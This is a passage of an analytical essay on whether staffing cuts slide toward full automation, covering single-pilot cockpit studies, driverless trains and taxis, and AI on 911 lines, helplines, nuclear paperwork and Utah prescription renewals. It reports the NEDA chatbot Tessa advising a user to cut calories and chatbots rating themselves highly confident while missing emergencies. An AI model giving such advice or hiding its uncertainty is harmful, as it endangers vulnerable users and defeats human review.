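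The crews with a newly woken pilot pressed the fire button after 1.0 minute on average, against 0.9 for the crews whose resting pilot had been awake for about an hour. They released the second extinguisher after 2.0 minutes, against 1.8. But one of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to act, so the captain did both jobs and checked his own work as best he could. The similar times are only weak reassurance, because a comparison of three crews with two could easily miss a serious difference, and the researchers ran no significance test. The two woken pilots whose sleep they recorded had woken from light sleep, which probably helped. Pilots who wake from deep sleep in the middle of the night may do worse.

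Four of the five pilots who stayed at the controls reported high fatigue, and several thought they had nodded off for a moment. They kept still to avoid disturbing their resting colleague, and they hesitated to end the rest period even when they knew the rules required it. One suggested that in an emergency the tired pilot might be a bigger problem than the one who had just woken up. No crew flew the same route with both pilots awake, so Fischer and colleagues could not separate the effect of being alone from that of a very early start.

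When a rest period ended early, crews also found it hard to work together again. The pilot who had been resting was still waking up and had missed more than an hour of the flight. One captain slowed down to give his colleague time, and later wondered whether eMCO might lead pilots to make unsafe decisions like this.

### Nine crews in an A350

Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, report a larger experiment, run in Munich in September 2024. Nine crews each flew two scenarios in an A350 simulator. In one, a passenger fell ill off the coast of Portugal, seemed to recover and then had a heart attack. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed. The captain was always the resting pilot, but he waited in a briefing room or at the coffee bar instead of sleeping, so the experiment tested the effects of his absence but not of sleep.

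In eight of the 18 flights, the lone pilot diverted to another airport without waiting for the captain to return and complete a recovery period. The crews later changed four of those eight choices. One lone pilot had picked Lisbon without noticing that it was closed. In another crew, the captain made the same mistake after returning to his seat, so having a second pilot does not always prevent it. Both crews eventually went elsewhere. Other lone pilots waited. One kept flying towards Iceland after the hydraulic failure, moving further from the airports in the British Isles, until his captain could take part in the decision. The aircraft's warning system was displaying an instruction to land as soon as possible.

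The nine lone pilots also differed in when they called the captain back after the passenger fell ill. Four did so after the first or second report from the cabin, and five waited until the heart attack made a diversion unavoidable. Several pilots said that in real life they would feel pressure not to wake a captain without good reason.

Most lone pilots coped with the workload. But after the hydraulic failure, three rated the mental demand between 8 and 10 out of 10, and one accidentally switched off the autopilot and noticed only because this set off another warning. Several pilots credited the A350's automation and said the failure would have been much harder to handle on an older Airbus. This is some of the best evidence for the manufacturers' case, because it suggests better equipment can make up for part of what a second pilot does.

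A returning captain was supposed to touch nothing and make no decisions for 15 minutes, to allow for grogginess. In five of the nine medical flights and six of the nine hydraulic ones, the captain began to help before the time was up. Pilots called the rule artificial. Their impatience was reasonable because they were wide awake, but a groggy captain might feel just as ready. Regulators should not count on crews to follow a safety condition in service if crews ignore it in an experiment while researchers are filming them.

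Niedermeier and Buch present their results as a search for hazards and make no claim about how often those hazards would occur. As in the A320 experiment, no ordinary two-pilot crews flew the same scenarios, so two pilots might have made some of the same poor decisions.

### What the manufacturers did not supply

The final report also covers dangers that neither experiment tested. If the cabin loses pressure suddenly at 35,000 feet, a pilot has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask in that time. A pilot alone at the controls must also stay strapped in, but healthy pilots average a little over two hours between toilet visits. If that pilot falls ill, somebody or something has to notice. In an older simulator study, colleagues took 90 seconds on average to spot a pilot pretending to be subtly incapacitated.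 The researchers found no instrument that could recognise every form of incapacitation. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but that may be too late, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

Manufacturers said that eMCO aircraft would have systems to monitor the pilot and to support briefings when the cockpit goes from two pilots to one or back to two. They did not explain how the monitoring would work or how well it would detect incapacitation. Rutten, Zon and Roelen also had no details of the briefing systems, and write repeatedly that they could not estimate how effective these would be.

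The researchers concluded that an equivalent level of safety could not yet be shown, which is a weaker claim than that eMCO is dangerous. They had incomplete information about the aircraft they were judging, and EASA adds that the assessment used the current cockpit as its reference, so a new design might pass. But the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to remove a pilot, and the manufacturers had a strong incentive to share any evidence that would have helped them. The experiments alone would be weak grounds for a ban, but they are adequate grounds for refusing permission, because nobody had shown how equipment would replace the second pilot's checks.

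The economic findings bear more directly on whether one step leads to another. The researchers assumed that limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same, so they expected no economic benefit from longer duty periods. An airline that paid for the new equipment and training would therefore have a strong motive to ask for longer hours next. The researchers found no sign that regulators planned to allow this. Still, a critic of slippery slopes should look for a first step that pays off only after a second one, and the unions could emphasize this incentive more than they do.

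### The argument since the verdict

According to Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, Airbus proposed in a 2022 presentation to design aircraft that could manage a drowsy or incapacitated pilot, reduce workload, help more with system failures and allow a safe toilet break on long flights. Supporters of smaller crews can add that one pilot is already alone while the other takes controlled rest, and that European rules allow a single pilot on some propeller aircraft with up to nine passenger seats. That permission has not spread to large airliners, which is weak evidence against a slippery slope. The permission also offers little support for smaller airline crews, since regulators accept a lower level of safety on small aircraft, partly because fewer people would die in a crash.

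The unions, who want such technology in two-pilot cockpits, can cite American accident records from 1980 to 1989, which Roelen and van Droogenbroeck reproduce. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases of pilot incapacitation and 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and each time the other pilot landed safely. Investigators are probably more likely to hear about an incapacitated lone pilot if the aircraft crashes, which would exaggerate the contrast, but the 51 safe landings are still good evidence for keeping a second pilot.

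The same researchers lend some support to the unions' argument linking eMCO to an empty cockpit. They conclude, much as Scherer did, that an airliner with one pilot for the whole flight would in practice have to be able to fly autonomously. The pilot would mostly monitor the aircraft and make decisions when something unforeseen happened. The link to autonomous flight is weaker for eMCO, because a second pilot is on board and the aircraft only has to stay safe until that pilot reaches the controls.

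EASA was nervous about publicity for the project. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) records that EASA asked the researchers to stop promoting their own website and preferred them to stay away from public events. The researchers also gave up a planned LinkedIn account after talking to EASA. They wrote answers to nine frequently asked questions to address growing criticism, but EASA had still not approved them when the project ended. However, the researchers consulted the pilots' associations as well as Airbus, Dassault and Embraer, and EASA then published results that set the proposal back. This counts against the suspicion a pilot might have that EASA was quietly preparing for smaller crews.

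Airliner cockpit crews have stopped shrinking at two pilots. EASA plans to prove the new technology in two-pilot cockpits before it considers smaller crews, but as of October 2026 the plan has no dates.

### Trains with their own tracks

Cities have run trains without drivers for more than forty years, mostly on lines designed for the purpose. Kobe in Japan opened one in 1981 and Lille in France followed in 1983. Computers control the speed, the stops and the doors, and staff in a control room watch the line. The tracks run through tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences, and many stations have doors along the platform edge. Paris opened a driverless line in 1998. Between 2011 and 2012, after fitting platform doors, it converted Line 1, which had used drivers since 1900. So removing drivers from new lines led to removing them from at least one old line, once the city had made the old line resemble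 the new ones.

Such lines have a good safety record, with occasional accidents. In 1993 a driverless train in Osaka failed to stop at a terminus, and more than 200 people were hurt. In 2019 one in Yokohama set off in the wrong direction because of a broken wire and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen passengers. The company put drivers back on its trains for almost three months, then removed them after repairing the fault.

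Many other lines are only partly automated. Trains on London's Victoria line have driven themselves between stations since 1968, but an operator still sits in the cab and starts each train. London's Docklands Light Railway has had no drivers since it opened in 1987, but every train still carries an attendant. Washington's metro returned to manual driving after a collision killed nine people in 2009, when the signalling failed to detect a stationary train. It could switch almost immediately because it had kept operators in the cabs of its automatic trains. They drove by hand for fifteen years before automatic driving began to return in late 2024.

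### Trains on shared railways

A mixed railway carries fast and slow trains, has level crossings and open track, and often has no doors along the platform edge. In 1983, after a long dispute with the unions, British Rail began running passenger trains between Bedford and London without a guard. The driver took over operating the doors, using mirrors and later cameras. Driver-only operation spread to many commuter lines, and when Southern extended it in 2016, the guards' union went on strike. Britain's rail regulator reviewed Southern's plans and concluded in 2017 that the method was safe with suitable equipment, proper procedures and competent staff.

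Trains with guards have fatal accidents too. In 2011 a guard at a Liverpool station signalled a train to leave while a sixteen-year-old girl was leaning against it, and she was killed. The harm that guards prevent is harder to measure, because accident figures rarely include a guard calming a fight or helping a passenger off a stranded train.

Driver-only operation began on Britain's main lines more than forty years ago, but it has not led to driverless passenger trains there, or even replaced guards on every service. Merseyrail, which serves Liverpool, agreed to keep its guards even after ordering new trains that a driver could run alone.

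Crew sizes on North American freight trains have followed a pattern more like that in cockpits, falling from about five in the middle of the last century to two by the early 1990s. Diesel engines left the fireman with little to do, and an electronic device on the last wagon replaced the crew in the caboose. Most trains have kept two people since then, partly because of laws that require them. One Canadian railway ran trains with a single operator. In July 2013 one of its operators, working alone, parked an oil train for the night above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, and it rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Within weeks the government required two people on trains carrying dangerous goods. Investigators later could not establish that a second person would have prevented the disaster.

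### From the driving seat to a remote desk

Companies that test driverless cars usually start with a safety driver, who watches the road and takes over when the software makes a mistake. Uber first put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record data. In autumn 2017 it cut this to one. About five months later, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated and criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Uber went back to two people when it resumed testing in December 2018, and sold its self-driving business two years later.

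Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, went further by opening rides with nobody in the driving seat to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. It has since expanded to other cities. When a car meets something it can't interpret, such as a confusing road closure, it sends a question to a remote assistant, who answers or suggests a path, but the software still does the driving. In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The number of cars in use per assistant must be somewhat lower, since some cars are always parked or charging. In 2023 Cruise, a rival then owned by General Motors, reported one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. These ratios leave out the people who clean, charge and rescue the cars.

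A ratio like Waymo's works only if the cars need help at different times. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. So many Waymo cars sent confirmation requests at once that the answers came late, and some cars stood still in junctions. Waymo suspended its service.

The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) estimated that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. All the researchers worked for Waymo, but the company publishes its crash data, so others can check the calculations. The distance is too short to compare deaths, because human drivers would cause fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles at the average American rate.

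Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), who did not work for a car company, found more mixed results in *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents*. Automated cars were less likely than human-driven cars to crash in most situations, but about five times as likely at dawn or dusk and twice as likely when turning. Many of the automated cars had safety drivers, and few of the crashes happened at dawn or dusk, so these figures are weaker evidence about Waymo's present service. Neither study compares a driverless car with the same car and an attentive safety driver, which would be the equivalent of two pilots with the new equipment. The comparison with ordinary drivers matters more for road safety as a whole, since few taxi companies would pay a safety driver to sit in a car that can drive without one.

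Companies can reverse staffing cuts even after removing the driver, as Cruise did. In October 2023 another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle in San Francisco. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks. Cruise put human drivers back in its cars the following year, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

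### Why some sequences stopped

| Sequence | Change in staff | What happens if the automation gives up | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-haul cockpits | Five to two by the 1980s | Someone must still fly and land the aircraft | Stopped at two |
| Purpose-built metros | No driver, from 1981 | The train stops on a protected track | Control-room staff remain |
| British driver-only trains | Two to one, from 1983 | The driver takes over or stops the train | Driver remains, and so do some guards |
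| North American freight | About five to two by the 1990s | The crew stops and secures the train | Mostly stopped at two |
| Waymo's taxis | No driver on board for public rides, from 2020 | The car pulls over or stops in the road | Remote staff remain |

The clearest difference between these vehicles is whether they can safely stop. A metro train can wait in a tunnel until help comes, and a driverless taxi can usually pull over, although some in San Francisco have blocked junctions. An airliner over the Atlantic has to keep flying for hours. This comparison weighs against leaving an AI alone with emergency calls, because a caller is not safe if the conversation simply stops.

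A closed environment makes it easier to remove the operator, but it isn't essential, since Waymo's driverless cars share the road with other traffic. Waymo simplifies the problem by limiting its service to areas it has mapped in detail and tested. Trains on Britain's main lines still have drivers, even though they meet fewer unexpected events than cars on a San Francisco street. Cost may be part of the reason, because a train driver's wages are spread over hundreds of passengers and a taxi driver's over only one or two.

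An independent regulator does not necessarily stop a sequence of staffing cuts. Regulators approved two-pilot airliners, driverless metros and driver-only trains because they thought the evidence was good enough. They can also refuse a step or reverse one, as EASA and California's motor vehicle department have shown. Regulators mainly change the evidence an employer needs, which matters most where accidents are too rare for the public to notice a small increase in risk.

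These cases refute the strong version of the slippery-slope argument, since several sequences of staffing cuts have stopped for decades. They do not give a usable estimate for the moderate version, because they are the famous cases. People write about the disappearance of the flight engineer and the arrival of driverless taxis, but rarely about a railway that considered removing its guards and dropped the idea, or a control room that cut one post in 1995 and has never cut another. Leaving these out makes slippery slopes look more common than they are. Disasters are also easier to remember than cuts that slowly made a service worse, so the selection understates gradual harm.

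In 2018 the International Association of Public Transport counted 64 fully automated metro lines in 42 cities, but they made up only about 7% of the world's metro network. A fair tally of staffing cuts would include every cut an industry made in a given year, famous or not, and follow each one for twenty years. It would also have to treat sequences of cuts that have stopped as unfinished, because the cuts may resume. Someone who counted cockpit crews in 1975, a decade after the two-pilot DC-9 entered service, could have reported that large airliners had settled at three crew members.

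## Language models in emergency calls, helplines, nuclear plants and prescribing

Evidence from cockpits and railways spans decades, but little of it concerns AI that converses or reads documents. Emergency centres, helplines, nuclear plants and prescribers have used such AI for only a few years, which is long enough to see how the early steps went, but it is too soon to say that a sequence of cuts has ended. News reports often treat these systems as large language models, but some are not.

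### Calls that never reach a call-taker

Most calls to American emergency centres are not about emergencies. In 2022, the centre in Arlington County, Virginia, took 78,552 emergency calls and 264,414 administrative ones. Calls about fire-alarm notices and towed cars alone took up three hours of every shift. The county began diverting such calls in 2023, as Kane explains in *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs* ("PSAP" is the official term for a 911 centre). The US government's 911 website hosts the paper, but Kane is the county's own operations manager.

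The software answers only the non-emergency number, and a call goes as follows:

1. A greeting tells the caller to hang up and dial 911 in an emergency, then asks the reason for the call.
2. The software compares the answer with lists of phrases, which the county compiled from about a month of real calls.
3. If it finds a match, such as storm damage, it asks the caller to confirm.
4. A caller who says no goes to a call-taker. A caller who says yes can have a text message with a link to the right web page.
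5. If the caller accepts, the software sends the link, says thank you and ends the call.

Callers can opt out at several points, so this system belongs on the "person on call" rung of the ladder of arrangements. If the caller accepts the link, no call-taker is involved. Someone with a real emergency who calls this number by mistake depends on hearing the greeting, opting out or saying something the software can't match.

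The software began with storm damage, then expanded to towed cars and graffiti, and by early 2025 it was handling about 285 interactions a day. There were 22,167 fewer administrative calls in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022, although the county had also hired a company to process tow notices, which probably explains part of the drop. Kane writes that the county was launching a bot that would converse in the caller's own language and answer from the county's web pages. Unlike the old software, this bot would compose its answers, so it could tell callers something false as well as send them the wrong link.

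All of this is limited to the non-emergency line, and Kane reports no cut to the centre's 53 full-time staff. He says the time saved is for emergencies.

### What New Orleans actually does

In August 2026, a newspaper story gave many people the wrong idea of how New Orleans uses AI on 911 calls. Tyler (2026), *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls*, reported in the Shreveport Times that the city was testing a new tool and that AI was now answering emergency calls. The headline added "instead of a human". The story was dated 28 July, although the city's 911 agency says the paper posted it on 6 August. National outlets repeated it. After the agency protested, the paper published a revised version on 10 August, *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies*, reporting that the AI handled some calls, mainly about crashes, and had done so for two years. The paper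 apologised the next day, as the agency reported in *Shreveport Times apologizes for incorrect story on AI & New Orleans 911* (2026).

*No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026) is the Orleans Parish Communication District's own account of its tool. The tool has been in use since autumn 2023, so even the corrected figure of "two years" is too short. It answers only when every call-taker is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported. If the caller doesn't confirm that they are ringing about that crash, the call goes back to the queue for a human. Callers who do confirm it can still stay on the line to give more information. The agency told Fox News that the tool can't end a call, send responders or decide how urgent a call is, and that it is not a large language model. However, its developers trained it on local 911 recordings,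 so it still has some of the unpredictability of a system that learns from data.

GovTech's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI* reported that every call from near a live crash goes to the AI immediately. The agency's narrower rule is more likely to be right, because Fasold repeated it in a radio interview. He also said that 911 callers reach a human 90% of the time, according to Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*.

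Whether New Orleans is an example of a slippery slope depends on these details. By the agency's account, the 911 tool came first and kept the same narrow job for almost three years, while the AI agent for 311, the city's non-emergency line, was still in development in mid-August 2026. That looks much more like AI keeping a limited role in emergency calls and then moving into less dangerous work. In the original story, the city put AI on 311 in April and was using it for emergencies by July. That would be a very strong example of a slippery slope, since the AI would have moved from questions about city services to matters of life and death in three months.

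It is less clear how firmly the agency has stopped expanding its use of AI. Fasold told Axios that an AI mistake on 311 is an inconvenience but one on 911 could kill someone, and that "we're never going to take that chance". In a written statement the same month, *OPCD responds to article on use of AI*, Fasold promised only not to add other kinds of 911 call "until and unless we can ensure its functionality". The agency is already trying the tool on other clusters of calls, away from the live system. If those trials go well, it could add those calls without breaking the written promise, though doing so would break the spoken one. Callers might be slow to notice, because the agent doesn't tell them it is AI.

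The agency checked every call the tool handled in its first three months and found no errors. On 1 January 2025, a man drove a truck into the crowd on Bourbon Street and killed 14 people. Fasold said that an AI agent answered the first two 911 calls before passing them to a human, and that the centre classified the attack as a hit-and-run for about 20 seconds. It is hard to see how the agent could have answered those calls if it acts only near a crash that someone has already reported, though there may have been another crash nearby. The delay was short, and a human might have made the same mistake, but the attack shows how hard it is to keep the promise that AI will never handle real emergencies.

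There is no sign that anyone lost a job because of the tool. Orleans Parish Communication District (2023) cited a national staffing crisis as a reason for adopting it, so the shortage came first. The agency's August 2026 statements include no staff numbers that would help show whether the tool has since made the city slower to hire.

Even the amount of time saved is uncertain. Fasold's figure of at least two hours a day appears to cover the whole centre, but IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls* reports him as saying that the tool frees roughly an hour for each dispatcher. Carbyne, the supplier, counted about 3,500 events in 90 days, or 39 a day. If each event was one call of about three minutes, the calls took about two hours a day in total, so the figure for the whole centre seems more likely.

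### A helpline without people

The clearest case of people losing their jobs is at the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA). Its helpline had run for more than twenty years, with about six paid staff and up to 200 volunteers. In March 2023 the staff voted to form a union, and about two weeks later NEDA told them the helpline would close. Nearly 70,000 people had contacted it the year before. NEDA said some of them waited a week or more for a reply, and that volunteers were hearing from more people in crisis than they could safely help. The union called the closure retaliation. NEDA denied this and said it had been reviewing the service for three years.

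NEDA planned to keep offering a chatbot called Tessa. At the end of May, days before the staffed service was due to end, the activist Sharon Maxwell reported that Tessa had advised her to count calories, weigh herself weekly and eat 500 to 1,000 calories a day less than she burned. Such advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa offline almost immediately.

Tessa was mostly a rule-based program, though people often describe it as a large language model. Researchers led by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft at Washington University in St. Louis wrote its messages in advance, and the program followed rules to choose among them. They designed it to deliver a short course on body image, not to replace a helpline. In a randomised trial with about 700 women at risk, it reduced worries about weight and shape. In 2022, Cass, the company that ran the software, added a generative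 AI question-and-answer feature. Cass's chief executive told NPR that NEDA's contract covered the change, but NEDA's chief executive said nobody had told her organisation about it. The harmful advice probably came from the new feature, because the researchers said the advice was not in the material they wrote.

The case is weak evidence that small staffing cuts lead to larger ones, because NEDA removed all its helpline operators in one decision. On the ladder, that is a move from people doing the work to nobody assigned. The software changed gradually, from a program that could only repeat approved sentences to one that could write its own, and NEDA, which was responsible for it, says it didn't know about the change. A limit on what an AI may do gives little protection if the supplier can change the AI without asking.

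The aftermath supports the critics more strongly. NEDA withdrew the chatbot within days but did not bring back the helpline, and has since directed people to other organisations' helplines. An organisation can switch off an AI quickly, but doing so doesn't restore the staff who used to do the work. The best defence of NEDA is that the old service was also failing many callers because of long waits, although long waits are usually a reason to hire more people.

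### Finding documents at Diablo Canyon

The search tool at Diablo Canyon also summarises the documents it finds, but workers decide what to do, which puts it on the bottom rung of the ladder. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* describes how Atomic Canyon, a start-up, built it from about 53 million pages of public documents from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. PG&E estimated that staff spent about 15,000 hours a year searching records, roughly the working time of seven or eight full-time employees, so faster searches could let a manager cut staffing costs. PG&E announced no job cuts, and federal rules set how many licensed operators a reactor needs regardless of how quickly staff can find documents.

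The tool at first searched only public regulatory documents, but PG&E planned from the start to widen its role and intended to add the plant's own instructions and reports in the third quarter of 2025. This addition raises the risk, because a poor summary of a maintenance procedure could mislead someone who is about to repair a pump, while a poor summary of a federal rule may delay some paperwork. Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, answers that workers can always go back to searching the old way. The summaries also leave the original documents unchanged, which protects people who still open them.

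Kneese doubted that AI at the plant "would stop there" but didn't give all the steps by which it would spread, and Lauderdale partly filled them in. He said there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running his nuclear plant "right now", and he expected it not to run nuclear plants "for a very long time". But he also said that as trust in the product grew, "we will pick other non-risky activities that will take off one-by-one". Here a supplier is describing how success with one task leads to approval for another. The word "non-risky" sets only a soft limit, because he didn't say who would decide what counts as risky.

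The Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee, a state-appointed body, learned about the tool from news reports. After two visits, in December 2024 and January 2025, it called the use of AI positive and raised no safety concerns. That seems a reasonable judgement of the tool it saw, but the committee made it before the tool was due to start on the plant's own procedures. Anyone who cites its approval to support a later version will need to check that the committee looked at that version too.

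Elsewhere in the nuclear industry, organisations are starting to use AI to write documents as well as find them. In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, announced that it would use Microsoft's AI to draft engineering and safety reports for nuclear licence applications, with people reviewing the drafts. This fits Kneese's prediction that generative AI would spread to new tasks, although the spread is at other organisations and still on the lower rungs of automation. It does not support the fear that AI will soon take over a control room.

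### Utah's plan to withdraw the doctor

Utah has set out its staffing steps in writing in advance. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used an AI chatbot there to handle renewals of about 190 common drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, but Utah can waive its own laws for promising AI products in what it calls a regulatory sandbox (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*).

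The patient proves their identity, names the drug and answers questions about side effects and changes in their health. The AI checks the earlier prescription and possible drug interactions, then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled drugs. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) requires the company to tell patients that they are dealing with generative AI and to report to the state every month. The agreement runs for 12 months, and either side can end it at any time.

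The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes a trial of AI prescription renewals that reduces doctors' checks over three phases. In phase one, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, a doctor reviews each renewal soon after the AI issues it and can contact the patient, who may already have taken the first pill. In phase three, doctors review only a random sample, and for most patients a person is at best on call.

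Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* puts phase one at 250 patients and phase two at the next 1,000. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* instead puts phase one at 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which could mean far more checking. The state requires consistent safety as well as the set number of cases before each phase ends. Even 250 cases without a serious error would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate of serious errors above about 1.2%.

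Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor wanted more information first, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one doctor thought the renewal appropriate. The 97% figure favors the AI, because no second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had approved, some of which a second doctor might have questioned. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

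Doctors thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it held back. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would spare some patients a needless delay, but the results so far would be from an older, more cautious version of the system.

About three months into the trial, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found weaknesses exploitable by deliberately misleading the AI, though the state thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

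Many doctors object to the plan itself. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the trial, because repeat medicines can have side effects and interactions that might go unnoticed in an automatic renewal. The board's head, Alan Smith, told Perrone that he and his colleagues first heard of the programme from the news. According to ICT&health's *AI schrijft zelfstandig herhaalmedicatie voor*, researchers at Harvard Law School and commentators in the New England Journal of Medicine argue that even a routine renewal is a clinical decision, which may depend on recent laboratory results. They would limit autonomous AI to clearly defined, low-risk cases.

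The state refused to suspend the trial, saying care was already safe because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. This is a good answer to a complaint about phase one, but the board mainly feared that the AI would renew prescriptions without that review. On that point, the state could only promise to check the results before moving to the next phase, which it has done so far. In July the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, but in October doctors were still approving every one, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

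Utah now also lets AI write first prescriptions for acne. A company called Nolla Health began using it for this in October 2026, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports. Nolla plans to withdraw doctors in a similar way to Doctronic, but faster.

| Doctors' checks | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, first acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
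| Before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Afterwards, every case | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Afterwards, a sample | All later patients | All later patients, at least 10% a month |

The lower numbers may be sensible, because Nolla's AI can choose only among eight creams and gels, whose likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. They could also reflect a shifting baseline, if officials now see 250 as normal and 100 as a modest reduction for a safer product. The state's written reasons for choosing 100 would help show which explanation is right.

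The timing is harder to defend. If Utah's phases are a real experiment, the results of one trial should inform the next permission, but the state allowed first prescriptions while Doctronic was still in phase one. The board's protest did have some effect. The state dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list, and Nolla had to meet the board before starting. A doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. August AI, another company with permission to handle renewals, must get written approval before reducing human oversight.

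## How language-model unreliability bears on the argument

A system is unreliable if it fails at a rate, or in a pattern, that the task does not allow, even when its average performance is good. Utah's plan makes each cut in doctors' checks depend on the AI making few errors, so errors that people notice can stop the cuts and slow a slide towards fewer staff. If the errors are rare or nobody notices them, the cuts can go ahead and the errors do harm later.

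### Good enough to justify a cut

An emergency centre might test three AI systems on 1,000 calls each before using one for 100,000 calls a year. The worst mishandles one call in 20, so it makes about 50 mistakes in the trial and the centre drops it. The best mishandles one call in a million, or about one every ten years. The third mishandles one call in 5,000. It has about an 82% chance of finishing the trial without a mistake, which would give the centre no reason to drop it. It would then make about 20 mistakes a year, and by the end of its third year it would have made more than the worst system made in the trial.

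The slippery-slope argument is strongest for AI systems that are good enough to justify staff cuts but not good enough to work alone. Critics who predict gradual replacement weaken their case if they also insist that language models are hopeless, since few employers would keep cutting staff because of a tool that visibly fails every day. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) consider an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools) that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest. They think it may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable on its own. However, the reviewer's corrections also make the tool look more dependable than it is, so a manager may decide to employ fewer reviewers.

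Whether people notice an AI's mistake depends partly on whether it overestimates or underestimates the danger. When an AI sends too many people to hospital, the waiting room fills and staff complain. But if it tells a man with a failing heart to see a doctor on Thursday and he dies on Wednesday, the emergency centre's records may show no sign of the mistake. The eating disorder charity NEDA withdrew its chatbot quickly because an activist published the advice it gave her. If a user had followed that advice without telling anyone, the mistake would have gone unrecorded.

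If human call-takers mishandle one emergency call in 1,000, an AI system that mishandles one in 5,000 would make a fifth as many mistakes, and rejecting it could lead to avoidable deaths. A critic therefore needs to know the human error rate as well as the machine's.

### How language models fail at an operator's job

A language model can write a false statement as fluently as a true one, an error known as fabrication or hallucination. Rabanser and colleagues mention a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. A business owner can look up the law afterwards, but a caller who hears an invented instruction for treating a burn will probably follow it at once. In nuclear paperwork, the harm would take longer to appear. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a test in which four leading models wrote hazard scenarios of the kind that process industries use, and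 only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. An engineer can throw out the invalid ones but will find it harder to notice a serious hazard that the model left out.

The same model may also answer the same case differently on different days. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems and lung disease, then repeated the questions about ten days later. ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically consistent answers to 94% of the questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash to 89% and Grok 4.1 to 85%. The companies may have changed their systems between rounds, so chance may not explain all the variation, but the cause would make no difference to a patient. Chatbots seem more consistent on narrower judgements. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn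 emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, gave each chatbot the same messages three times and got almost identical ratings of urgency.

Having the AI pass doubtful cases to a person is an obvious safeguard that fails when the AI is confident but wrong. The chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested rated their own confidence, and 96% of the ratings were "high". The ratings were also "high" in all 23 cases where a chatbot failed to treat an emergency as one, so a rule that sent low-confidence cases to a human would have caught none of them.

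An AI's confidence ratings can be accurate on average and still be useless for deciding which of its decisions to check. If it reports 90% confidence in every decision and gets 90% of them right, its confidence matches its record perfectly, but nobody can use the ratings to tell which decisions are wrong. Rabanser and colleagues use "calibration" for how well confidence matches the record, and "discrimination" for how well it separates good answers from bad ones. They found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination had generally improved on only one of their two sets of tasks.

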